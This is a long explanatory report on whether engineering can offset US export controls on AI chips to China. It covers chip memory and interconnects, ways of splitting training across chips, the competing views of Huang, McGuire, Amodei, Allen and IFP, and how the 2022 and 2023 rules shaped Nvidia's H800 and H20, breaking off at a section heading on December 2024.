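# Can engineering make up for export controls on AI chips and the links between them?

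## How AI chips work together and what export rules can limit

Export controls on AI chips are government limits on selling certain processors, and the parts and machines used to make them, to buyers in particular countries. The United States has applied such controls to China since 2022. They cover accelerators, the chips that do the matrix arithmetic behind large AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used accelerators, and Huawei is China's leading designer. Chinese firms that cannot buy the best accelerators have tried to get more out of weaker ones through software, model design and faster networks. Whether they succeed depends partly on how chips work together, because training a large model takes thousands of chips that share the work and constantly exchange data over links called the interconnect. Slower links, slower chips and smaller memories each limit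 performance in a different way.

### Inside one chip

An AI chip has two main components, logic and memory. The logic consists of one or more pieces of silicon, called dies, that carry the arithmetic units. The memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sits in stacks beside them. According to a September 2026 study of Huawei's chips by Epoch AI, a research organisation, manufacturers pile memory dies on top of one another and connect the stack to the logic through thousands of tiny wires, which move data far faster than the wiring of an ordinary circuit board.

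Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, is a common yardstick. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives its speed as about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and its memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second. The chip can therefore do nearly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, and any job that does fewer than that per byte leaves arithmetic units idle. This imbalance has long been growing. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

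The US rules express arithmetic power as total processing performance (TPP), which Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, write as

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MAC TOPS} \times b$$

Here MAC TOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, and *b* is the length of the numbers in bits. The formula includes a 2 because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. The H100's peak of 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip runs about twice as fast, but the numbers are half as long, so the TPP is about the same. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the die. Limiting it restricts small chips that have a modest TPP but that a buyer could use in larger numbers. Both measures are peak figures, and, as Del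 Sozzo and colleagues point out, neither includes memory capacity or bandwidth.

### Why one model needs thousands of chips

Memory limits alone force developers to split a large model across many chips during training. Besides the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, the chips have to store a gradient (the direction in which to adjust) and some running averages for each parameter. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an online book based on more than 4,000 training experiments, puts the total at 1,120 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so such a model fills 14 of them before it has processed any text, and a model with 405 billion parameters fills 81.

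Finishing training in a reasonable time requires splitting the work across many more chips. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word). *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, in How To Scale Your Model, gives a total of 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. A single H100 at full speed would need about 200 years to do this, while ten thousand at 40% of full speed would need less than three weeks. The most advanced models now take tens of thousands of chips to train, according to Epoch AI.

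Two kinds of network link AI chips. A scale-up network, such as Nvidia's NVLink, joins a limited group of chips so tightly that they can work almost as one. A scale-out network, often InfiniBand or Ethernet, joins many such groups into a cluster and is much slower. In Nvidia's current rack of 72 chips, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others in the rack but only 100 to anything outside it. Older systems have groups of eight, called nodes. Some nodes use H800s, which are H100s with NVLink slowed to comply with the 2022 rule. For these, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives 200 gigabytes per second in each direction inside the node and 50 outside. Data sheets usually add the two directions together, so they list the same NVLink as 400.

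### Four ways of splitting the work

Each training step runs a batch of text through the model, works backwards through the model's layers to compute the gradients, and then updates its parameters. Engineers divide this work among chips in four main ways, and usually combine several.

In data parallelism, each chip, or each group of chips that together hold one copy of the model, processes its own share of the batch. Once per step, all the copies combine their gradients so that they stay identical. This transfers a lot of data, roughly one number per parameter, but the transfer isn't urgent, because a chip can send the gradients of the last layers while it computes those of the earlier ones. The volume depends on the size of the model and not on the amount of text, so giving each chip more text allows more time for the same transfer to finish during computation. For Google's TPU v5p, How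 To Scale Your Model puts the break-even point at 850 to 2,550 tokens per chip per step, depending on how many of the chip's links carry the traffic. Batches contain millions of tokens, so most training runs easily exceed this, but diminishing returns limit how large batches can usefully get.

Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across chips. A layer is mainly a multiplication by a large matrix. If eight chips each hold an eighth of the matrix, each produces a partial result, and the chips must combine these results before the next operation can begin. This exchange happens several times in every layer, and the chips have little other work to do while they wait. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* reports that throughput typically fell by about 43% when this kind of split was spread over two eight-chip nodes instead of one.

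Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips, say layers 1 to 4 on the first and 5 to 8 on the second. Only the intermediate results at each boundary cross the links, and in the same book performance fell 14% when going from one node to two. The drawback is that the last chip sits idle until the first has finished. Engineers reduce this idle time by feeding the batch through in small portions. With *p* stages and *m* portions, the idle time is (*p* − 1)/*m* of the useful time, or about 22% for eight stages and 32 portions. More elaborate schedules reduce it further.

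Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. This reduces the arithmetic, but every expert must still be stored in some chip's memory, so engineers place different experts on different chips. Sending tokens to their experts and returning the results takes two all-to-all exchanges per layer, in which every chip may send data to every other. The backward pass repeats both.

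Nvidia's engineers, in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), give the amount that each chip sends in one such exchange as approximately

$$T \cdot K \cdot h \cdot \frac{EP - 1}{EP}$$

where *T* is the number of tokens on the chip, *K* the number of experts per token, *h* the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, and *EP* the number of chips that share the experts. As *EP* grows the fraction approaches 1, so the volume soon stops rising. The trouble is that more and more of it has to leave the node, where bandwidth drops by about a factor of ten. *Expert Coupling in MoE Pretraining* (2026) contains a direct measurement on a 12-layer test model. With two experts per token, the exchanges took 13.5% of the step when the experts sat in one node and 44.8% when they sat in four. With six experts per token, the share went from 24.0% to 60.4%.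 (These figures include time that chips spent waiting for slower neighbours, so the links don't account for all of it.)

Tensor parallelism therefore needs the fastest links, and engineers normally keep it inside one scale-up group. Pipelines and copies of the model can run over the scale-out network. Expert parallelism is harder to place because it moves a lot of data in every layer, and the experts of a large model often don't fit into one node.

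### When a slow link costs nothing

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a real job achieves. *Piper* (2026), a study of mixture-of-experts training, splits it into two factors, the share of peak speed the chip reaches while computing and the share of each training step it spends computing. An H100 usually reaches 80 to 85% of its peak speed while computing. If it also waits for data during half of every step, utilisation drops to about 40%, and 10,000 chips do only as much arithmetic as 4,000 running constantly at peak speed.

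How long a chip waits depends on two times. Computing time is the number of operations divided by the speed of the chip. Communication time is the number of bytes divided by the speed of the link. If the chip can compute and communicate simultaneously throughout, the step takes as long as the longer of the two:

$$T_{\text{step}} = \max(T_{\text{computing}},\ T_{\text{communication}})$$

A step takes the sum of its computing and communication times if the chips must do one after the other, and only the longer of the two if they can fully overlap them. Real systems fall between these limits. The sum is never more than twice the longer time, so perfect overlap can at most halve the time a step takes.

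Take an invented job in which each chip computes for 100 milliseconds per step and exchanges 8 gigabytes over a link of 200 gigabytes per second. Communication takes 40 milliseconds, and with full overlap the step takes 100. Now halve the speed of the link. Communication takes 80 milliseconds and the step still takes 100, so the slower link has cost nothing. (Without overlap, the step would have gone from 140 milliseconds to 180.)

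Now suppose the job has to exchange 19 gigabytes instead of 8. At full link speed, communication takes 95 milliseconds, slightly less than the computing it overlaps with, so the step again takes 100 milliseconds. At half speed, communication takes 190 milliseconds, and so does the step. Training takes almost twice as long, even though the chip is the same and the overlap is still perfect.

With full overlap, halving the link speed doesn't slow the work as long as communication originally took no more than half as long as computing. Engineers with slow links can try to meet that condition by sending fewer bytes, doing more arithmetic per exchange, or improving the overlap. Overlap takes some capacity away from computing, because on Nvidia's chips the software that moves data normally occupies some of the processor cores that do the arithmetic. None of these methods helps much with a slow chip,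 because once computing takes longer than communication, better communication saves no time. The only ways to speed up the work are then to use more chips or a model that needs fewer operations.

### What limits training and what limits use

A language model goes through pre-training and post-training before anyone uses it. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Each chip handles thousands of tokens at a time, so it uses each parameter it reads from memory in many operations. The chips' arithmetic speed therefore usually limits pre-training, as long as the links between chips are fast enough, which they may not be for mixture-of-experts models.

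Inference, the everyday use of a finished model, has two phases with nearly opposite hardware needs. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, which resembles training and is often limited by how fast the chips can do arithmetic. During decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, and the chips have to read its parameters from memory again for each new token. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) estimates that decode performs about two operations per byte, while the hardware could perform several hundred. Measurements in *FengHuang* (2025) on Qwen3, a Chinese model, show that decode needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

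Serving many users together reduces memory traffic per token, because the chip reads the parameters once to produce a token for each user. It doesn't help with the key-value cache, the model's stored record of the conversation so far. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this part of the work stays limited by memory bandwidth however many users share the chip, because each user has a separate cache that the chip re-reads at each step.

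Links matter in decode too, though specialists differ on which property counts. Ma and Patterson argue that the messages are small and frequent, so delay matters more than bandwidth. Zhao and colleagues calculate a ceiling on decode speed from bandwidth alone. In their example, each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time, and the exchanges for one layer move about 6 megabytes, which takes 121 microseconds over a link of 50 gigabytes per second. Doubling that for two alternating half-batches and multiplying by 61 layers gives 14.8 milliseconds per token, or 67 tokens per second for each user. At 900 gigabytes per second, the ceiling would be about 1,200 tokens per second. The calculation is idealised and ignores delay, so it doesn't refute Ma and Patterson, but it does suggest that slow links limit how fast a mixture-of-experts model spread across many chips can answer.

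A finished answer contains far less data than the gradients chips exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use this difference in a proposal for arms-control-style verification. A group of 128 chips could exchange data freely among themselves, but very little could pass in or out of the group. The group could still serve users, since text would get through, but it could not send or receive the gradients needed to join a large training run efficiently.

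Post-training, which turns the raw model into a useful assistant or problem-solver, falls between the two. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the ones that score well. Writing the attempts is inference, and Zhao and colleagues call its speed a critical bottleneck. Memory bandwidth therefore matters more in this kind of post-training than in pre-training.

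### What a rule can limit

A government that wants to hold back another country's AI can act at five points:

- A limit on link speed hurts jobs that move a lot of data per operation, such as tensor and expert parallelism, and costs nothing where communication still finishes before computing does.
- A limit on arithmetic power, through TPP or performance density, slows pre-training and prefill most, and leaves the buyer needing more chips for the same work.
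- A limit on memory slows decode and the reinforcement learning that relies on it, and if it also covers separate HBM stacks, it restricts how many chips a foreign manufacturer can complete.
- A limit on the machines that make chips, above all the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, holds down the quality and number of the chips that a country can produce for itself.
- A limit on remote access stops users from renting chips in a data centre abroad, which a ban on shipping the hardware leaves them free to do.

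## Three answers to the question and the case for each

People who have followed the US export controls since 2022 disagree about how well they have worked. Some think engineering has already defeated the controls. Others think no amount of engineering can replace chips that China doesn't have. A third group thinks the answer depends on what a rule limits, and that the United States began by limiting the wrong thing. Few people deny that many weak chips can, in principle, do the work of fewer strong ones, so the dispute is mostly about how much that helps China.

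### Engineering defeats the controls

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, made this case in *Whack-a-Chip* before most people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek. Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. The model matched or beat other leading open models on several benchmarks. Tencent states in its documentation that it trained the model on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the US limits and could legally sell in China.

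Tencent's published training code shows ways to save work besides the mixture-of-experts design. The code handles many numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which can make training on Nvidia's A100 up to 2.5 times as fast. Software from Microsoft divides the parameters, gradients and running averages among the chips, so none has to hold a complete copy. Chips in different servers exchange data directly instead of through each server's main processor. The H20 has more memory than the H100, 96 gigabytes against the usual 80, so engineers can divide a model into fewer pieces.

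None of these methods changes a chip's TPP. A hardware threshold stays fixed while software steadily raises what a chip just below it can do. Nvidia also has strong commercial reasons to keep designing chips that fall just below each new threshold. Gupta and colleagues expect stricter thresholds to run into the same problems. They suggest that Americans train models on restricted hardware to learn what Chinese labs could do with it.

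Their paper puts the H20 at about three quarters of the H100's performance, which is too high. Based on figures in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, the H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's peak arithmetic power. That makes Tencent's result more impressive. But Tencent hasn't disclosed how long the training took, so the example shows that H20s can train a good model without showing how many chips and how much time it takes.

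Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to find more efficient ways to use what they have.

Huawei's leaders describe their strategy in similar terms. Ren Zhengfei, the company's founder, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that Huawei's individual chips were still a generation behind American ones. He said Huawei used "mathematics to compensate for physics" and "group computing" to make up for the limits of single chips, according to the translation in Global Times' *The more open the country, the more it will drive our progress*. Physics here means the size of transistors, which depends on machines that Huawei can't buy. Mathematics means better algorithms, and group computing means linking many chips, as Huawei does in its supernodes.

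Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave the most detailed recent version of the case in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Huang argued that AI is parallel work, so a country with plenty of electricity can use four or ten times as many chips. American data centres are short of power and need as much computing as possible from each watt. He said that China has data centres standing empty and fully powered, and can use chips that waste energy. When Patel objected that Chinese chips use older memory, which might be almost ten times slower, Huang replied that "Huawei is a networking company" and would link more chips together.

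That reply rests on a sound technical idea. If two chips each hold half of a model, they can read their halves at the same time, and their memory bandwidths add up. But splitting the model also increases traffic between the chips, so performance depends heavily on the network.

Huang also said that transistors improved by about 75% between Hopper, the generation of the H100, and its successor Blackwell, while the chips as a whole became 50 times better. By his account, most of the gain came from chip design, networking and software, which limits on chipmaking machines don't restrict and in which China has excellent engineers. Huang didn't say how he measured the 50-fold improvement. A top Blackwell chip has only about four times the peak arithmetic speed of an H100, so the figure presumably comes from particular workloads.

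Huang was most worried about software. If DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first, he said, it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation". DeepSeek gives its models away, and developers around the world build on them. Models tuned for Huawei's chips would run best on those chips, which would give buyers in India, the Middle East or Africa a reason to choose Huawei over Nvidia. The controls would then have created the competitor they were supposed to hold back. Patel pointed out that American labs already run their models on several makers' chips, so tuning a model for one maker's chips doesn't necessarily shut out the others. Huang answered that moving a model takes a great deal of work. Later that month DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model, which it had adapted for Huawei's hardware, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*.

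Huang has an obvious interest in this argument, since the controls have shut Nvidia out of most of a very large market, but it has still influenced policy. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* reports that the Trump administration approved H20 sales partly to keep Huawei from having China's market to itself, whereas the Biden administration had tried to make the American lead as wide as possible.

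### Engineering cannot replace missing chips

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the State Department and the National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, accepts much of what Huang says about linking chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025, he said that US officials had assumed in their own analyses that China could link its chips without any loss. They didn't find this reassuring or alarming, because they were counting something else:

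$$\text{total computing power} = \text{performance per chip} \times \text{number of chips}$$

A better network can raise utilisation, to at most 100%, but it raises neither factor. McGuire gives the example of a company that can fit 15,000 chips into one system but can make only four such systems.

Both factors depend on chipmaking machines. China's most advanced chip manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and without them it has largely stayed at what the industry calls 7 nanometres. Nvidia last used that generation for the A100 in 2020. As Nvidia moves to smaller transistors, each Huawei chip falls further behind, and Huawei has to make up the difference with more chips. McGuire roughly calculates that if China's total output of computing power is a tenth of America's, and the gap in quality between the two countries' chips then grows six- or sevenfold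 in two years, China would have to make 60 to 70 times as many chips as before to match America's output.

The baseline of one tenth is only an assumption, but McGuire repeats the exercise in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), using the plans that Huawei and Nvidia had announced that year. He concludes that Huawei's output would shrink relative to Nvidia's even if Huawei at least doubled the number of chips it made each year. Demand is also growing. By his figures, the computing power used to train a leading model has risen about fourfold a year since 2018, so a country whose supply grows more slowly than that falls further short of the chips it needs, even as it makes more.

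*On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Amodei, 2025) argues against the remaining possibility, that better algorithms will make up for the shortage. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek. He wrote the essay in January 2025, days after a new DeepSeek model caused a sharp fall in Nvidia's share price.

Amodei's argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that models get steadily better as developers put more computing power into training them. Suppose a $10 million training run produces a model that can do 40% of some set of coding tasks, and a $100 million run produces one that can do 60%. An improvement that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. Amodei says a more capable model is worth so much that companies put the saving into training a better one, and spend as much as before or more. An efficiency gain therefore doesn't reduce the number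 of chips a leading lab wants. Once the method is known, a lab with ten times as many chips can apply it to all of them.

He also argues that DeepSeek's low costs followed an existing trend. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek-V3 was also somewhat weaker than the best American models of a year earlier, which by his estimate would halve the expected cost again. A training cost one eighth of theirs would therefore have been on trend. Both figures are his rough guesses, and he calls the scaling analysis oversimplified.

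In Amodei's view, the controls work if they keep China from getting millions of chips. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need that many and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that the controls were never meant to keep China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. A billion dollars' worth of trade can be hidden, but ten or a hundred billion is much harder to hide.

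An advantage in chips could grow quickly. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms yield a gain of about threefold a year and that computing power grows 4.6-fold. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites these figures in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from early 2025. On these estimates, a lab that expands at the industry's pace gains nearly fourteenfold a year from the two combined, compared with threefold for a lab that can't add chips.

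Allen also disputes the claim that scarcity made DeepSeek inventive. He writes that every leading AI company was already looking for ways to use less computing power, and that DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund that built its own data centres, was doing so before the controls existed. He thinks people who credit the controls with DeepSeek's success fail to compare it with what the same engineers would have done with more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to Allen's centre, thought there was no telling how capable the team would be with more computing power.

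Nobody can observe that alternative history, and people who appeal to it describe it differently. Amodei thinks DeepSeek had perhaps a half to a third as many chips as a major American lab and wasn't much more constrained than its rivals. If he is right, the controls had done DeepSeek little harm by January 2025 and would start to matter only as the largest systems grew. Liang's complaint implies they were already hurting it. Both accounts are compatible with the view that chips are decisive, but they differ greatly on how well the controls had worked by then.

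### The result depends on which limit a government chooses

Allen agrees with McGuire and Amodei about the value of chips, but thinks DeepSeek's success exposed a real failure. The 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic power and link speed. Nvidia could therefore slow only the links, as it did in the A800 and H800. According to Allen, there was almost no large-scale smuggling of the better chips while Chinese companies could legally buy these two. It took off only after October 2023, when a new rule banned them. Smuggling is expensive and risky, so its rarity before then is fairly good evidence that buyers didn't much mind the slower links.

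On this view, DeepSeek is weak evidence about export controls in general. It trained V3 on chips that a poorly designed rule had allowed, and a rule that limited computing power alone would have blocked their sale from the start. Allen expects the controls to have their greatest effect later, when leading labs increase their computing power by another factor of 10, 100 or 1,000.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) finds a similar fault in the next set of rules, which limited arithmetic power and performance density. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has little arithmetic power but very fast memory. IFP's *The H20 Problem*, from spring 2025, reports that the H20 is about 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference. That fits decode's dependence on memory bandwidth. IFP argues that officials had treated inference as secondary just as reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning were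 making it central to building models as well as using them. It proposes either limiting memory bandwidth or banning any data-centre chip packaged with HBM that the rules already control when sold separately.

IFP draws a different lesson from Hunyuan-Large. US rules also forbid exporting such chips for use in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. IFP calculates that Tencent would have needed at least four months to train the model on a system small enough to comply, and thinks the company probably used a larger one. If so, nobody had enforced the rule in the case Gupta and colleagues examined.

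In autumn 2025 IFP turned to the B30A, a chip that Nvidia wanted to sell in China and that the Trump administration later declined to approve. According to press reports it would have had half the performance of Nvidia's best chip, the B300, at about half the price. A limit on individual chips would count that as a large reduction. IFP instead worked out what it would cost to match a B300 cluster by buying twice as many B30As. Servers would cost about 10% more, networking would cost twice as much, and energy about 20% less. In a typical cluster, servers account for 71% of the cost, networking for 19% and energy for 10%, so

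$$0.71 \times 1.1 + 0.19 \times 2 + 0.10 \times 0.8 \approx 1.24$$

IFP estimates that the weaker chips would make the cluster only about a quarter more expensive, which a government could easily subsidise. The estimate is only a rough one, based on reported prices and the ratios between older chips. It also assumes that the buyer can get as many chips as it wants at a price that reflects their lower performance. But Huawei's chips offer much less performance for the money, and Huawei can't make nearly enough of them.

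IFP concludes that performance per dollar and the number of chips matter more than the power of any one chip. If linking is that cheap, the most durable limits are limits on the number of chips. In the short term, that means not selling chips like the B30A. In the long term, it means stricter controls on HBM and chipmaking machines, including the older deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, some of which China could still buy at the time.

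Even a well-chosen limit can fail if it is badly timed or weakly enforced. Allen reports that news of the planned HBM controls leaked in August 2024, four months before they took effect, and that Huawei used the time to stockpile at least a year's supply. Huawei also obtained millions of processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through shell companies. SMIC mainly lacked American machines for etching, depositing and inspecting layers on the chip, and it got some from other Chinese firms that had bought them legally. Allen therefore thinks the best rules can slow China down but doesn't expect them to stop it. He thinks the United States can't count on a lead of more than a year or two, however strict the rules are.

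### Three questions that the debate runs together

These answers conflict less than they seem to, because people who ask whether engineering can make up for the controls often have different achievements in mind.

The least demanding goal is to build a good model, and almost everyone agrees that Chinese labs can do so. Tencent and DeepSeek had done it by the end of 2024. Amodei placed DeepSeek-V3 close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and Allen considers its innovations genuine. Another strong Chinese model is therefore good evidence against the view that the controls would keep China out of the field altogether, but it is little evidence against McGuire's argument, which allows for such models.

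Matching the leader is harder, because the leader keeps improving. It is also a question about one lab rather than a whole country. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas estimated that the United States would have about three times as many AI chips as China by the end of 2025, but argued that this total mattered less than whether China could gather enough of its chips in one place. He judged that China could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and might keep up at several times that size. He expected the strategy to fail once a single model needed millions of chips, perhaps by 2030. Even McGuire, whose argument rests mainly on national totals, told ChinaTalk that China might be able to support one truly competitive company if it put all its resources into it. National totals therefore don't settle whether the best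 Chinese lab can keep up for the next few years. They matter more for how many such labs a country can have and how many experiments each can run.

A lab may also match the leader's model and still be unable to offer it to many people. In early 2025 DeepSeek suffered outages and stopped accepting new users for a time. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it more likely ran out of computing power. He contrasts it with OpenAI, which was then serving 400 million people a week. Allen is inferring this cause, though the later return of sign-ups fits his explanation. The number of AIs running also matters for harmful uses, and Patel suggested to Huang that a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand.

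The same distinction came up in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion of Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong. One objection was that China could steal the first extremely capable models, in which case a shortage of training chips wouldn't matter. The reply was that China probably still wouldn't have enough chips to run them on a competitive scale.

Huang's fear about models tuned for Huawei is a separate concern about whose chips and software the rest of the world will use. He told Patel that the United States should always have the best chips and the most of them. He can hold that view and still oppose the controls because he thinks China already has enough computing power to create the dangers that worry supporters of the controls. Someone who mainly wants to keep the most capable models in American hands for another year or two could accept everything he says about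 Nvidia's market and still support the controls.

### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about what the United States should want, which evidence about chips can't resolve. Much of the rest is about facts. Allen assumes that a better-chosen limit in 2022 would have worked, but Nvidia might have found a way around that one too. The two sides also need to know how much speed DeepSeek lost to the slowed links and how much engineering effort it spent making up for them. If both amounts were small, that would confirm that the cap on link speed was a poor choice.

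Huang's argument holds only if faster networks make up for weaker chips in real workloads as well as in peak figures, and if Chinese developers can train leading models on Chinese chips, which is harder than running finished models on them. McGuire's depends on whether the supply of chips and memory sets a ceiling as low as he expects. Amodei's depends on whether efficiency gains help both sides or mainly the side with fewer chips. Anyone who cites a Chinese model as evidence has to know how much of the work ran on Nvidia chips that its makers obtained despite the controls, because a good model trained on smuggled or rented H100s is better evidence about enforcement than about engineering.

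## Whether a better-chosen limit would have held

Between 2022 and 2026 the United States changed its limits on AI chips for China several times, and Nvidia designed new chips to comply with two of the versions. In each chip, Nvidia cut what the rule then in force measured and kept most of the rest. That makes these chips the best evidence on Allen's claim that a limit on arithmetic alone would have worked from the start.

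### October 2022: two tests joined by "and"

The first limit came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau (BIS) is the part of the Commerce Department that writes and administers export rules. Exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it met both of these conditions:

- Its connections to other chips could carry 600 gigabytes per second or more, adding up all the connections in both directions.
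- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, came to 4,800 or more.

Later rules call the second figure TPP. BIS gave 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits as examples that just reach the threshold. Exporters had to use the manufacturer's highest advertised speed for ordinary calculations, not the higher speeds some chips reach by skipping zeros. The link test also covered chips that a buyer could reprogram to reach its threshold, so slowing the links with a reversible software setting wasn't enough to avoid it. But the test left out traffic between a chip and its memory, and the rule put no other limit on memory bandwidth.

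Both thresholds are just low enough to cover the A100, Nvidia's top chip of 2020. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 4,992, and its NVLink runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The H100 exceeds both thresholds by a wide margin. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the originals' speed in the arithmetic AI uses but had NVLink slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the H800 also lost some of its 64-bit performance. The two thresholds didn't require this cut, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.

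When a rule joins two tests with "and", a designer can avoid it by failing just one, and will naturally pick the one that customers care about least. The other test then limits nothing. The H800's TPP was more than three times the threshold, and could legally have been thirty times the threshold as long as the links stayed slow. If the rule had used "or", Nvidia would have had to keep the chip below both thresholds.

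BIS probably restricted only chips that met both tests because either test alone would catch chips it did not mean to control. A link test would catch network switches and other chips that move a lot of data but calculate little, and an arithmetic test would catch some gaming chips. BIS had to make special arrangements for those gaming chips when it adopted an arithmetic test by itself a year later.

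### October 2023: arithmetic and density

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials had learned that some chips outside the first limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". They dropped the link-speed test and required a licence for any chip that exceeded "either of two parameters", as the Bureau put it in its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). The parameters were the old arithmetic threshold and performance density, which is arithmetic performance per square millimetre of die.

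The new rule had two tiers, and a chip falls into a tier if it meets either condition in that row.

| Tier | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
| Lower | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Exporters needed a licence for data-centre chips in the upper tier, and the government would normally refuse one for China. For the lower tier, they had to notify BIS, which had 25 days to decide whether the sale could go ahead without a licence. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800.

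The density test exists to stop buyers from combining many small chips. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a die of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. If a company cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the main threshold, and a buyer could link four of them to get roughly the original back. But each would have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4, and the rule would catch it. The company would have to cut the design into ten pieces to get each below a TPP of 1,600, where the density test stops applying.

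Nvidia took the opposite approach with the H20. It kept the H100's large die and turned off or slowed most of the arithmetic, which left a peak of 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

$$\text{TPP} = 148 \times 16 \approx 2{,}370 \qquad \text{density} = \frac{2{,}370}{814} \approx 2.9$$

The H20 misses the lower tier's first condition by just over 1% and its second by about 9%, so Nvidia didn't even have to notify BIS. The large die was essential, because the same processing performance on a die half the size would have given a performance density of 5.8 and put the chip in the lower tier.

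| Chip | TPP | Density | NVLink (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 | caught | caught |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 | allowed | caught |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | allowed | allowed |

The H800 and H20 are nearly opposite designs. The H800 kept all the arithmetic speed that matters for AI but lost more than half of its link speed. The H20 lost 85% of its arithmetic speed, kept the full link speed and gained memory bandwidth. The H20 can send about 15 times as much data over NVLink as the H800, relative to its arithmetic speed.

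### Why a poor training chip can serve users well

Pre-training depends mostly on arithmetic, so the H20 is slow at it. The Llama 3 training run that would take ten thousand H100s less than three weeks would take ten thousand H20s about four months at the same utilisation. The H20s might finish somewhat sooner, because their arithmetic is so slow that they would rarely wait for data to arrive over the links.

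Decode, when the model writes its answer, depends mostly on memory bandwidth. The H20 can do 37 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, compared with nearly 300 for the H100. When a chip produces one token for each of several users at once, using a model with 16-bit parameters, it reads two bytes for each parameter and does two operations with it per user, or one operation per byte for each user.

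With up to 37 users, memory bandwidth limits the speed of both chips, and the H20 is about 19% faster because it has about 19% more bandwidth. Above 37 users, the H20 is limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. The H100 catches up at about 44 users, and from about 300 it is nearly seven times as fast. On this calculation, the H20 would suit a service with few users but not a busy one.

The calculation leaves out the key-value cache, which the chip reads separately for each user. In long conversations, the cache can make up most of the data the chip reads, and the H20 then keeps its advantage with far more users. Models that reason at length before answering build up large caches, as does the reinforcement learning that trains them. The IFP's finding that the H20 is about 20% faster than the H100 at inference almost exactly matches the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths, so it applies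 to work limited by memory bandwidth, not to prefill or to large groups of users with short conversations.

### December 2024 and April 2025: memory and the H20

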